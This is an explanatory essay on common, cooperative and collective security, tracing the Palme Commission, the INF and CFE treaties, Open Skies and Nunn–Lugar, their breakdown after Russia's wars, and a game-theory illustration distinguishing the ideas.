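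Negotiations had begun in 1981. Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s and the older missiles they were replacing. The Soviet missiles were already in place, while the American ones had yet to arrive. Moscow proposed a ceiling of 300 missiles and aircraft on each side, counting British and French nuclear forces towards the Western total. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983 as American missiles began to arrive, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

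The talks made progress only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. In February 1987 he stopped making a deal on these missiles conditional on limits to Reagan's missile shield, a linkage of the kind the Commission had warned against. He and Reagan signed the INF Treaty that December. By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed every missile it covered, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994).

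| Country | Missiles at the centre of the dispute | Other missiles | Total destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 654 (SS-20) | 1,192 | 1,846 |
| United States | 677 (Pershing II and cruise) | 169 | 846 |

Under the 1987 INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many ground-launched intermediate- and shorter-range missiles as the United States, because the two countries had agreed to end with equal numbers, in this case none. Each gave up the weapons that most frightened the other but kept its long-range missiles and those carried by submarines and aircraft. Each could still destroy the other, but neither had ground-launched missiles of the banned class near the other's cities.

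Inspectors had to confirm all this, and no earlier arms agreement between the two countries had allowed them on site. Within 90 days of the treaty taking effect, each side's inspectors counted the other's missiles at declared bases. They then watched crews blow the missiles up or cut them in half. In *The INF Treaty*, Roland Lajoie, the American general in charge, described a visit to the Kapustin Yar test range, where the missile lay in a canister open at both ends so his team could measure it and confirm it was an SS-20. Each side could also visit former missile sites at short notice, 20 times a year for three years, 15 times a year for the next five and 10 times a year for the last five, a total of 185 visits over 13 years.

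The Commission may have had some influence on the treaty. The International Peace Bureau's *Common Security Report 2022* (2022), relying on Arbatov's memoirs, says that discussions in the Commission changed his view of the world and that he in turn influenced Gorbachev. Hans Dahlgren, who had worked for Palme, recalls that Gorbachev cited common security in March 1986. Both accounts come from people who favoured the idea, and Arbatov may have exaggerated his own role, but the timing is consistent with such influence.

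The treaty lasted three decades. In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, American intelligence believed that Russia had combined two legal tests to develop what was in effect a mobile missile with a banned range. The treaty allowed a party to fire a missile more than 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher if it meant to deploy the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia was believed to have done this, then fired the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile launcher.

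Russia denied that the missile existed, and later said it existed but could not fly that far. It accused the United States of placing missile-defence launchers in Europe that could also fire cruise missiles. Inspection rights had ended in 2001, so neither government could settle the argument with a short-notice visit. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. In August 2025 Russia said it would no longer observe the moratorium it had declared on deploying such missiles.

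China also contributed to this, because two rivals accept parity more easily when neither has to worry about a third. China had never joined the treaty and was building missiles of the banned ranges, and both Russian and American officials complained that the treaty restricted their countries but not China.

### The Commission's plan for the United Nations

Restraint between the superpowers would not stop other wars. Palme counted some 130 to 140 local wars since 1945, nearly all in the developing world, and warned that any of them might draw in the major powers. The Commission therefore also wanted a stronger United Nations.

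The Palme Commission's report, *Common Security*, proposed a procedure for border conflicts. The Security Council and the Secretary-General would step in early, sending first fact-finders, then military observers, and then troops, ideally before any fighting began. Palme called this "a first step towards collective security". He said the permanent members would have to agree to it, and he hoped they would, since each could then expect its opponents to stay out of remote conflicts too.

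The Commission's report contains both common security, for rivals who can destroy each other, and collective security, for border wars elsewhere. In its mild version of collective security, UN troops would deter an invasion by their presence without taking sides in the dispute. The French translation renders "common security" as *sécurité collective*, the usual French term for collective security, so readers can't tell from the term alone which idea a passage is about.

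### Unequal regimes, cheats and conquerors

Many people in the West disliked the idea of giving a dictatorship the same standing as a democracy. While the Commission worked, Soviet troops were fighting in Afghanistan, and Poland's communist government imposed martial law to crush the trade union Solidarity. Barry Blechman, an American expert who worked for the Commission, recalls that American arms control groups received the report well but that the press and political establishment mostly did not.

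A defender can reply that a Soviet warhead would do the same damage whatever one thought of the Soviet government. The right to security is a right not to be attacked, and recognising it does not mean approving of how a government treats its people. The Commission's refusal to assign blame also made it easier for Vance and Arbatov to sign the same text.

This is a good answer in principle, but it leaves a practical problem. Palme praised the peace movements for pushing governments towards restraint. The movements could march freely in Bonn and London, but in Moscow the police harassed the small independent peace group that formed in June 1982. Public pressure therefore fell much more heavily on Western governments, and parity in weapons does not correct that.

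Critics also said that common security rewards cheating, because one side can quietly break its limits and gain an advantage while the other keeps them out of concern for joint survival. Palme dealt with a version of this objection when he defended the Commission's most disputed proposal, a zone in Europe free of battlefield nuclear weapons. Commanders might feel pressed to use such weapons early in a war, so the Commission wanted both sides to withdraw them from forward areas once they had agreed on rough parity in conventional forces.

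Critics objected that the zone would have little military value and that an army could quickly bring the weapons back. Palme answered that if the zone had little military value, agreeing to it carried little risk. He added that each side could demand inspections, and that the time needed to bring the weapons back would reduce the pressure to use them early.

His answer works well for limits that a state would gain little by breaking. Neither superpower could have made itself safe by cheating, because extra missiles would not have saved it from destruction. But states also want things other than safety. Russia's 9M729 missile did not change what Russia and the United States could do to each other, but it added to the threat against European cities, and the treaty provided no punishment for it. The injured party could only complain or leave, and leaving also freed Russia from the limit.

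Another objection is that deterrence kept the peace and produced the INF Treaty. The European Leadership Network's *The Demise of the INF Treaty* (2019) credits the treaty to the combination of deployment and talks. The European Network Remembrance and Solidarity's *NATO's double-track decision* makes the stronger claim that Soviet leaders could neither give up their missiles nor keep up in a technological race, so NATO's decision began the end of the Soviet Union as a superpower.

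The dates support the deterrence argument on one point. Moscow rejected Reagan's offer of zero in 1981, when NATO had no missiles to trade, and accepted zero in 1987, when it had hundreds. The Soviet Union is very unlikely to have scrapped 654 SS-20s for nothing. But at first, the deployment alone led to a walkout and a very dangerous autumn. American missiles were already in Europe in 1984, with no agreement in sight, and the Soviet leadership changed before the talks succeeded. NATO had also promised from the start to "halt, modify or reverse" its deployment in return for a concrete agreement. Without that promise, Soviet leaders would have had much less reason to make concessions.

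Common security has a deeper difficulty with deterrence. Palme wanted common security to replace deterrence, yet his reason for cooperating was that each side could destroy the other, and deterrence relies on the same fact. If both sides disarmed until neither could destroy the other, they would lose that reason. One could reply that they would still know how to rebuild their arsenals, so the danger would never quite go away. The Commission's near-term proposals would have left both superpowers with large arsenals, and in that form common security looks like a safer way of living with deterrence.

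SIPRI's conference addressed the question directly. The conference volume includes an essay called "The death of deterrence" and one by Thomas Schelling, an American deterrence theorist who had long argued that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants.

The most serious objection is that common security may not work against a rival that wants conquest. The Commission's argument works best when both sides are motivated mainly by fear. If one of them wants its neighbour's land, reassurance may only lead it to expect no resistance, as British conciliation did with Germany in the 1930s. Defenders can point out that even a conqueror wants to survive, so it has reason to avoid nuclear war. That protects the other nuclear power, but it may not protect other countries. An aggressor can use the shared fear of nuclear war to keep its rival from helping the victim.

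### Common security after the invasion of Ukraine

On 3 January 2022 the leaders of the five permanent members of the Security Council jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Reagan and Gorbachev had said the same in 1985, and it was also the Commission's starting point. Seven weeks later Russia, one of the five, invaded Ukraine, a country without nuclear weapons, while threatening to use its own.

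Russia invaded Ukraine while three organisations were finishing a report for the Commission's fortieth anniversary, the Olof Palme International Center's *Common Security 2022* (2022). They called the invasion a "catastrophic breakdown in common security" and a flagrant violation of the UN Charter, and urged both countries to reach a ceasefire and a peace settlement without delay. The Commission had avoided assigning blame for the arms race, but Russia's army had crossed a border, and the three organisations held its government responsible.

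They also wrote six new principles. These keep the call for nuclear disarmament and for dialogue in place of force, and add everyone's right to freedom from fear and want, trust between peoples, the rule of law, and rules for new military technologies, including AI. The new list covers much more than the old one, and the original argument does not support all of it. Two nuclear rivals have to cooperate because each can destroy the other. Poverty and inequality may be excellent reasons to cooperate, but they do not make two hostile governments depend on each other in the same way.

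Some of the recommendations stay close to the 1982 idea of common security. They call for governments to restore the INF Treaty, starting with a moratorium on deploying such missiles in Europe, and for Washington to resume strategic talks with both Moscow and Beijing. Others belong to collective security. They would give the UN General Assembly more authority over security, so that one state could no longer paralyse the "UN common security system", which is the Charter's collective security system, with its Security Council and veto.

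The International Peace Bureau, one of the three organisations, goes further in its own notes and wants to dissolve military alliances, NATO above all. The Commission had treated NATO and the Warsaw Pact as the parties that would have to agree. The Bureau does recognise that China, India and others now matter as well as the two old superpowers. With more powers involved, a bargain based on parity is harder to design, as the fate of the INF Treaty had already shown.

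Supporters can still point out that NATO and Russia have avoided fighting each other directly since 2022, even though NATO governments have armed Ukraine heavily and Russia has repeatedly threatened them. Common security and deterrence both predict such caution, so the war does not settle the argument between them. It is clearer evidence against the broader hope that rivals who accept their shared danger will also leave their neighbours alone. Sweden, Palme's own country, applied to join NATO in May 2022 and became a member in March 2024, after some two centuries outside military alliances.

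## Cooperative security: the 1990s program of consent and openness

Common security assumed that the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and expected to stay enemies. The Soviet Union dissolved at the end of 1991. Russia still had enough missiles to destroy the United States, but its economy was shrinking and its troops were going home from Central Europe. American officials now worried less about a Russian attack than about Russia losing track of its nuclear weapons. Under cooperative security, a program written for this situation, all governments would agree to have armed forces that could defend a country but not conquer one, and would let others check that they kept the agreement.

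The phrase "cooperative security" is slightly older than the 1990s program. In the *International Encyclopedia of Political Science* entry *Cooperative Security*, John Steinbruner, who directed foreign policy studies at Brookings, traces it to the Gorbachev years. Soviet forces in Eastern Europe seemed prepared to overrun Western Europe if war came. Some Americans began to think this could be a defensive plan by a country that remembered the German invasion of 1941. If so, the two sides could negotiate confidence-building measures, such as notice of manoeuvres, that made surprise attack harder. Each would accept the other's right to defend its territory, and both would restrain offensive operations.

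After the Soviet collapse, the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, funded a project to extend this principle to all governments. The foundation's president, David Hamburg, and Senator Sam Nunn of Georgia inspired the work. Carter, Perry and Steinbruner (1992) set out the idea in a short essay, *A New Concept of Cooperative Security*. Nolan (1994) then edited *Global Engagement*, a 593-page volume by a consortium of 34 scholars and officials. By the time it appeared, William Perry was US secretary of defence and Ashton Carter was working on Soviet nuclear weapons for the Clinton administration.

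### Forces that can defend but not invade

*Cooperative Engagement* (Carnegie Quarterly, 1994), the foundation's own summary of the book, reports that the consortium defined cooperative security as a principle that works through "institutionalized consent" instead of threats of coercion. Governments would agree on standing rules in advance and keep them mainly because the rules suited them. Vetschera's *Cooperative Security* quotes a definition that gives the purpose as preventing any state from assembling the means for a successful attack, so that its neighbours would have no need to prepare against one. Deterrence differs because it discourages an attack but leaves the attacker's army in place.

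The consortium accepted the defence of home territory as a state's only legitimate military aim. A government would need international consensus to send forces abroad. Nolan's contributors wanted agreements on the size, technical make-up, investment and operating practices of all military forces. Investment and practices matter because a modest army can still be dangerous if it is buying bombers or rehearsing an invasion.

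Arms limits and openness about military movements depend on each other. Suppose two neighbours may each have 1,000 tanks, and the defender places 250 in each of four border sectors. If the attacker secretly gathers 800 tanks opposite one sector, it outnumbers the defender there by more than three to one, which military planners often treat as enough to break through. If the defender sees the tanks gathering, it can move 350 of its own to that sector and cut the attacker's advantage to four to three. The limit is also needed, because without it the attacker could build 3,000 tanks and attack openly.

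The limits had to apply to every state, and Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, the lawyers who wrote on compliance for the volume, thought that no such system could work if more than half the world felt threatened or cheated by its rules. Leonard Spector and Jonathan Dean, two arms control specialists in the consortium, concluded that for the system to work, a state has to feel safe from neighbours of similar strength, from much stronger powers, and from a weaker state that might suddenly overtake it. A rule that only froze existing forces would leave weak states exposed to strong ones, so the agreements would have to reduce or offset the gap between them.

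The consortium had trouble keeping to this principle. Spector and Dean counted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) among the foundations of a future global system, along with the European agreements and a growing acceptance that states may use force only in self-defence or joint enforcement. But the NPT allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members. India never joined, and called the treaty discriminatory. Jagat Mehta, a former head of India's foreign ministry, wrote in the Boston Review that nuclear weapons became a symbol of prestige when Britain kept its own without a plausible military reason. He thought non-proliferation would advance only when every nuclear state recognised that the weapons' drawbacks outweighed their benefits.

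Mehta also saw a problem with making territorial defence the only legitimate military aim. Many governments in poorer countries used their armies mostly against rebels and dissidents at home. Even if they had no plans to invade anybody, they would hesitate to join a cooperative order that made this harder. He wanted the United Nations to make states register all arms sales, and expected both buyers and sellers to resist. The UN set up a register of major conventional weapons in 1992, but reporting to it is voluntary.

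### How members would know that others comply

The consortium expected compliance to be voluntary. The system would have no central authority, and its members would have given up most of their ability to attack one another, so the threat of military retaliation could not be the main reason for keeping the rules. The Chayeses argued that a state would keep to a limit as long as it believed that the limit was consistent with its own security and that the others were generally observing it. (They later developed this into a general theory of why states obey treaties.)

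The second belief depends on transparency, which means that all parties have the information that shows whether limits are being kept. States exchange reports on their own forces, then check one another's reports using inspectors, aircraft and satellites. If something does not match, the state concerned has to explain and justify it to the others. This reassures honest members that nobody is taking advantage of them, and it discourages would-be cheats, who have to expect discovery. The parties can impose sanctions, but they demand an explanation first.

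North Korea was testing this procedure while the consortium was writing. In 1992 it told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that NPT members keep their promises, that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so more than once. The inspectors asked to see two sites where they suspected it had stored waste from the separation. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the treaty.

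The self-report, the independent check and the demand for an explanation had all worked, but North Korea's government declined to explain itself. In 1994 the United States persuaded North Korea to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors, and the freeze lasted until the end of 2002. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspection gave other governments thirteen years of warning, but none of them found a way to end the program in that time.

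### From denying technology to disclosing its use

The consortium also wanted to change how rich countries handled dual-use technology, meaning goods and knowledge with both civilian and military uses. Western governments had long refused to sell nuclear- and military-related technology to countries that lacked it. *Global Engagement* argued that this policy of denial was failing because governments enforced their export controls poorly and applied them inconsistently. It said that selling to some countries and refusing others made the refused countries resentful and led them to buy in secret.

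The authors expected denial to work even less well in the future because trade and finance were crossing borders more freely and more countries were training scientists who could develop the deadliest weapons without outside suppliers. Once a country can make a machine itself, refusing to sell it one only prevents the seller from seeing what the machine is for.

They proposed disclosure instead. Companies and governments would share information about a technology from its source to its final use, and independent monitors would check that the buyer used it as declared. In return for access, the buyer would accept this monitoring. If a buyer broke the rules and cooperation failed, the others would need political and, as a last resort, military means of enforcement. Carnegie Quarterly calls the change "admittedly risky". The same disagreement has returned in American policy on AI chips, which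 relies mainly on denial.

Iraq is good evidence against denial, but it also poses a problem for disclosure, because a state that discloses most of its activities can use its good record to hide the rest. During the 1980s Iraq bought machine tools and other equipment for its weapons programs from European companies, often through front companies, despite export controls. Iraq was also a member of the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear site at Tuwaitha and found nothing wrong with the material it had declared. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on uranium enrichment in undeclared buildings, and the inspectors learned the scale of this work only after the Gulf War.

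In 1997 the IAEA adopted a stronger agreement that gives its inspectors access to undeclared places, though only in countries that accept it. Breakout remains a danger even with full disclosure, because a country may report everything honestly for ten years, learn what it needs, and then expel the inspectors, keeping knowledge that its suppliers can't take back.

### What governments built

Carter and colleagues pointed to the INF Treaty, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons known as START, and the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty as agreements that already put the principle into practice. They complained that, apart from the limits on long-range nuclear forces, these agreements covered only Europe, and did so unsystematically.

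The first European measures covered military exercises, because an army can use one to hide preparations for an attack. The Helsinki Accords of 1975 introduced advance notice of large exercises, and later agreements made the rules stricter. Members of what is now the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE) give 42 days' notice of exercises above a certain size, invite observers to the largest, and exchange information about their forces. According to Carnegie Quarterly, this removed most chances to use an exercise to prepare a surprise attack or frighten a neighbour.

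The CFE Treaty, which NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in November 1990, limited the weapons needed for a large offensive. Each side could keep 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Warsaw Pact had far more tanks and artillery than NATO, so it had to give up far more. By the end of 1995 the parties had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons. Inspectors from each country could check the others' bases.

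The Open Skies Treaty of March 1992 let members fly unarmed aircraft with agreed cameras and sensors over one another's territory and required them to share the pictures. Twenty-seven states had signed it by 1994, including Russia and Belarus. It was most useful to countries with no spy satellites, which could look for troop concentrations without relying on what the United States chose to tell them.

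These agreements show that governments will accept such rules, but all of them came before the October 1992 essay, so they don't show that the program led to them. The program is more likely to have influenced the Nunn–Lugar program, which Congress created in late 1991 and named after Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar. Steinbruner writes that the Carnegie project was directly instrumental in starting and developing Nunn–Lugar. He took part in the project, so he may overrate its influence, but Nunn's role in both makes the claim plausible.

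Under Nunn–Lugar, the United States paid for equipment and technical help to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons and the missiles, bombers and submarines that carried them. By Steinbruner's count, it spent about $1.8 billion between 1991 and 2007, and the two countries jointly deactivated about 2,500 delivery systems, or about $720,000 per system even if all the money is counted toward deactivating them. Americans also worked with Russians at nearly all the permanent sites of Russia's nuclear forces, which would have been unthinkable ten years earlier.

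Long-range missiles had also remained in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. All three gave up the warheads on their territory, and the last were in Russia by the end of 1996. Ukraine held out longest for guarantees. In December 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its independence and borders in return for the warheads.

### How the European agreements came apart

The parties to the CFE Treaty handled its first serious dispute much as the Chayeses would have hoped. The treaty set special limits for the northern and southern edges of Europe, called the flanks, which included Russia's North Caucasus. When Russia went to war against separatists in Chechnya in December 1994, it wanted more weapons there than the treaty allowed, and by the deadline of November 1995 it was over the limit. Russia argued that the rule no longer fitted its security needs. The other parties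 did not simply accept the breach, but in 1996 they agreed to redraw the flank zones.

NATO's enlargement caused more trouble, because the treaty's limits assumed two alliances. In 1999 Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, which the treaty counted in the Eastern group, joined NATO. That year the parties signed a revised version with separate limits for each country, but NATO governments refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised. Russia replied that the two matters were unconnected. It also objected that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had joined NATO in 2004 without belonging to the treaty, so nothing limited the forces NATO could station there.

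Russia suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in December 2007 and invaded Georgia eight months later. Its forces were below the treaty's overall limits at the time of the suspension, so the limits were not stopping it from building a larger army. NATO members stopped sending Russia data under the treaty in 2011. Russia formally withdrew on 7 November 2023, and the NATO members that belonged to the treaty suspended it in response.

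The Open Skies Treaty did not take effect until 2002, and its members then flew more than 1,500 missions. The United States left in November 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Russia left in December 2021. The remaining members still fly over one another, but few of them ever had much reason to fear one another. The United States could do without the flights because it had satellites, but its smaller allies, which had asked it to stay, lost their flights over Russia.

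Cooperation under Nunn–Lugar also ended. Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013, saying it no longer needed the money, and late in 2014 it refused most further American help with guarding its nuclear material. By then it had seized Crimea, in breach of its promise to Ukraine.

The OSCE's rules faced their hardest test in February 2022, when Russia had more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine. The rules let members ask one another to explain unusual military activity. Ukraine did so, but Russia gave no explanation, stayed away from the meeting Ukraine then requested, and invaded nine days after it. Commercial satellite images had shown the troops for months, and the American government had published its warnings. Several European governments still doubted that Russia would attack, because they could see the troops but didn't know whether Russia had decided to use them.

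An advocate of cooperative security could reasonably reply that the system had already collapsed by 2022, since Russia had not observed the CFE Treaty for fourteen years, but this does not explain why it collapsed. The agreements worked while Russia was weak and wanted good relations with the West. When it recovered and wanted to control its neighbours, it could leave each agreement with few consequences.

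### How much force the program needs

The program's proponents put coercion last. But a system of limits needs some answer to a state that refuses them, and their answers differed. The Chayeses thought that skill combined with "collective muscle" would bring even a stubborn violator into line. The consortium suggested that its limits need not apply to a future force of truly international character, and one of its chapters covers when joint military intervention would be justified.

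In their winter 1996–97 article *Competing Visions for U.S. Grand Strategy*, Barry Posen and Andrew Ross gave this part of the program much more weight. They compared four strategies open to the United States and treated cooperative security as collective security with arms control added. They argued that someone would still have to stop any aggression that arms control failed to prevent, and that only the United States had the aircraft, intelligence and transport to lead such operations. It would therefore need large forces, might have to fight in several places at once, and would probably have to win several wars before other aggressors took the rule seriously.

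Their main criticism was that states would still have to fight for victims who mattered little to them, which is the old weakness of collective security. Supporters answered that states are now so closely connected that distant wars do matter to them, because those wars produce refugees and set bad examples. They also argued that arms control would keep the aggressor's army small and easier to stop. The war in Bosnia, which began in 1992, counts against the first answer. It was in Europe and produced more than two million refugees and displaced people, yet outside powers took over three years to use enough force to end it. The second answer is stronger, but it applies only to aggressors who have accepted the limits.

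Posen and Ross also doubted that a coalition could build a general reputation for stopping aggression. A government thinking of attacking its neighbour wants to know whether outsiders care about that neighbour, and it learns little from their record in another region. The defeat of Iraq in 1991 did not stop the wars in Yugoslavia, which began the same year. Deterrence may hardly matter once states lack the means to invade, as supporters of the program could argue, but it would still be needed while some states have accepted limits and others have not. Carnegie Quarterly, though friendly to the program, admits that it is unclear what would happen in that period.

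Democracies would supply most of the coalition's troops, and Posen and Ross thought their voters would not accept many deaths in wars that seemed remote. The United States announced its withdrawal from Somalia within days of losing 18 soldiers in Mogadishu in October 1993. Perry's answer was the kind of force used in the Gulf War, where sensors, stealth aircraft and precision weapons had defeated a large army with few coalition losses. But a force able to do this is also the most effective offensive force in the world. If the United States keeps it while other countries restrict themselves to defending their territory, the program violates its own rule against discrimination. Giving the force to an international body would avoid this problem, but no government has ever handed over such a force.

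Finally, Posen and Ross thought that the program asked too much of arms control, which would have to find and stop every serious attempt to build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Chayeses claimed only that transparency would produce substantial compliance. That level of compliance is enough for tanks, because a country can't conquer anybody with fifty hidden ones, but five hidden nuclear weapons would change the balance with all its neighbours. So this criticism is weak for the CFE Treaty and strong for Iraq and North Korea.

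The careers of Perry and Carter, two of the three founders of cooperative security, partly support Posen and Ross. Evidently neither man thought that a policy of prevention ruled out striking first. As defence secretary in 1994, Perry had the Pentagon prepare plans for a strike on North Korea's nuclear reactor, though the administration chose to negotiate. He and Carter then wrote *Preventive Defense* (1999), which *After the Cold War*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes as largely an extension of the 1992 essay. In June 2006 they argued in the *Washington Post* that the United States should destroy a North Korean long-range missile on its launch pad if the North continued preparing to test it.

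### Steinbruner's explanation of the limited results

The third founder, Steinbruner (2008), instead argued in *Consensual Security*, written during the American occupation of Iraq, that security depends more on getting others to accept common rules than on force. He thought no country could expect others to consent to its dominance. He wanted governments to rely mainly on active monitoring for protection and to subordinate deterrence to reassurance. Any use of force would draw its legitimacy from standards the parties had already set together.

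Steinbruner used nuclear materials to illustrate what monitoring could add. Each nuclear state kept its own accounts, which the others could not read, so even the American government's estimate of the number of nuclear weapons in the world was uncertain by 5,000. That error seemed tolerable when the two main arsenals held more than 10,000 weapons each, but it is much less so if a terrorist group needs only one weapon, or the 10 kilograms of plutonium he treats as equivalent. He proposed a common accounting system that would track every weapon and every comparable quantity of material without revealing the weapons' design or location. It would take decades to complete, and he noted that many specialists thought it could never account for everything.

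In his encyclopedia entry Steinbruner called the results of the Carnegie project significant but more limited than the original idea. He blamed continued deterrence in both countries, and American policy in particular. The United States had reduced its nuclear force but kept enough weapons on alert to devastate Russia and threaten its ability to retaliate. It had also lost interest in treaties with Russia and grown more interested in striking first. Russian officers who cooperated with Americans on securing warheads still had to plan for an American attack, which limited how much they could show their visitors.

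Steinbruner's explanation is persuasive for the years it covers. Russia had reason to be secretive about weapons that it might need to hide from the United States, and it is hard to reassure a rival while keeping thousands of warheads ready to launch within minutes. But his explanation for why a program based on consent failed is that the main governments did not consent to it. Realists, who hold that national interests conflict and that states can protect them only with superior power, had predicted this from the start. They argue that Washington and Moscow kept their deterrents because neither could be sure what the other would want in twenty years.

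Steinbruner thought the future of cooperative security depended on whether the realists were right. In the opposing view, which he called globalist, massive aggression had become very unlikely because no country had the incentive or the capacity for it, and war would damage the economic performance that every government now depended on. Globalists saw the main danger in civil violence and terrorism, against which governments would have to cooperate. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though it sold most of its exported gas to Europe and held some $300 billion of its central bank's reserves in Western countries. It kept fighting after losing access to the reserves within days and most of the gas sales within two years.

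## How to tell the three apart

Cooperative security broke down where governments wanted incompatible things, most clearly when Russia wanted control over its neighbours. The Palme Commission had designed common security for rivals who expect to keep wanting different things. The two ideas are easy to confuse because both lead governments to limit arms and admit inspectors, and because diplomats often use one name for the other. Five questions distinguish them from each other and from collective security, collective defence and deterrence.

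### Five questions

| Question | Collective security | Common security | Cooperative security | Collective defence | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom do members want protection from? | Any member that turns aggressor | A known rival, and a war that neither could survive | Any state that could prepare a surprise attack | Outsiders, usually known in advance | A known adversary |
| Who must belong? | Enough states to outweigh any attacker | The rivals themselves | Ideally every state with forces to limit | Only the allies | Nobody else, since one state can do it alone |
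| What must they do in ordinary times? | Keep forces ready and stay impartial | Hold back the weapons the rival fears most | Keep only defensive forces and open them to checks | Plan and train together | Maintain a believable threat |
| What follows a violation? | All the others punish the violator | No fixed penalty, but more danger for both | A demand for an explanation, then pressure, with force last | The allies fight the attacker | The threatened harm |
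| Must their aims be compatible? | Yes, for nearly all members | No, but both must want to survive | Yes | Yes among allies, no with the enemy | No |

These are the pure forms, and governments mix them. The Canadian peace researcher Hanna Newcombe (1990), in *What is Common Security?*, compared collective security with criminal law, because legislators do not know in advance who will break the law. Common security, she wrote, suits a world in which "we know all too well who our predesignated enemies are". Members of a collective security system also plan how to respond to an attack, whereas rivals who rely on common security concentrate on preventing one, since little could be done after a nuclear attack.

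Newcombe's comparison also shows a moral weakness in collective security. A criminal court punishes the person who broke the law, but collective security punishes a whole population, most of whom knew almost nothing about their government's plans.

Two states can practise common security by themselves, but collective security needs at least three, because if one of two members attacks, the only other member is the victim. Cooperative security can start with two neighbours, but an arms limit that leaves out a third neighbour with a large army would soon seem reckless to both.

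A government can't fully meet the everyday duties of both collective and cooperative security, because an army that can only defend its own territory is of little use to a distant victim.

How a government would respond to a bad inspection report is a better clue to which idea an arrangement relies on than the inspections themselves, which are useful in all three. Inspectors can supply evidence for punishing a violator, show two enemies that neither is preparing what the other fears most, or routinely inform a whole region about everyone's forces.

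The two Koreas agreed on confidence-building measures in the early 1990s but did not carry them out. The five questions suggest that an agreement between them would have relied on common security, even if it borrowed every tool of the 1990s program. Each government would still have feared a known rival, and their aims were incompatible because each claimed at that time to be the rightful government of the whole peninsula. The Japanese diplomat Shigeru Tsumori (1998), in *協力的安全保障と集団安全保障* ("Cooperative Security and Collective Security"), also thought that a nuclear-free zone on the peninsula could count as common security, but he thought "cooperative security" might become the better name as the measures grew more varied.

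### Compatible aims and shared values

Cooperative security assumes its members have compatible aims, because they promise to keep only the forces they need for defence. A government that wants its neighbour's land would have to give up that ambition to keep the promise. Under common security, it can go on wanting the land, as long as it wants to survive more.

Even supporters of cooperative security disagree about how much members must have in common. Cohen and Mihalka (2001) took opposite sides in their joint volume, *Cooperative Security*. Richard Cohen held that members must share basic liberal democratic values, because lasting security between states has to start with the security of the individual. He thought the League of Nations failed in large part because liberal democracy, fascism and communism could not live together inside it.

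Michael Mihalka argued that states without common values can still cooperate if their ruling elites are confident of a common future and think they will do better together than alone. His example was the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose members had avoided war with one another although many were not established democracies. He doubted, however, that such governments could agree on how to deal with wider threats to the region.

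Mihalka's argument is stronger when it comes to keeping limits. Two dictatorships have compatible aims if both are content with their borders. Democracies can still have incompatible aims, as when two of them claim the same island. Cohen needed shared values because he expected members not only to keep limits but also to act together, sometimes with force, in countries outside the group.

The distinction holds even though cooperative security started with the superpowers. *The Asia-Pacific Security Lexicon* (2007), a dictionary of regional diplomatic terms, traces an early discussion to a 1988 article by John Steinbruner on stability between the United States and the Soviet Union. He chose the phrase to set his idea apart from common security, and he mainly recommended that both sides adopt essentially defensive military postures. The idea grew out of the suspicion that Soviet forces in Europe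 were there for defence. If that was right, the two countries' military aims were already compatible, and they only had to prove it to each other.

### An illustration with two players

The difference between the three ideas also shows up in a simple game. The numbers are arbitrary and serve only as an illustration.

Two states each decide whether to restrain themselves or to race. If both restrain, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that the rival restrains. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Since *p* can't be more than 1, racing is always worth more. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma because each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, yet both would do better if both restrained.

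Advocates of common security say that 5 overstates the value of racing alone, because the state that races ahead frightens its rival into a desperate act or builds something that endangers its own people too. If the real value is 3, racing is worth 2 + *p* and restraint is worth 4*p*, so restraint is at least as good when *p* is at least 2/3.

Collective security can leave the 5 as it is. The other states impose a penalty of 2 on whoever races alone, which also lowers the value of doing so to 3 and the threshold to 2/3. These states are not players in the game, and the result depends heavily on whether they act. If they impose the penalty with probability *q*, the threshold becomes 2/(1 + 2*q*). If they impose it three times out of four, a state needs to be 80 per cent sure that its rival will show restraint before restraint is worthwhile. If they impose it half the time, the state needs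 to be certain, and if they impose it less often than that, restraint is never worthwhile.

The same formula covers common security if *q* is a government's confidence that the advantage of racing is an illusion. A leader who thinks there is an even chance that the lead would be real, and worth the full 5, is in the same position as one who faces a penalty half the time. But a penalty can restrain a leader who is convinced that racing would bring a large gain, whereas common security can't restrain him until he changes his mind and his rival knows he has.

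Cooperative security starts from a payoff of 3 for racing while the other state restrains. Reports and inspections make restraint more attractive by giving each state better grounds for believing that the other is holding back, which raises *p*. They also warn a state early when its rival starts to race, so it loses less by having restrained itself. If this raises the lone restrainer's payoff from 0 to 1, restraint is worth 1 + 3*p*, and the threshold falls to 1/2. If each state puts *p* at 60 per cent, then without early warning restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so both race. Early warning raises the value of restraint to 2.8, so both hold back.

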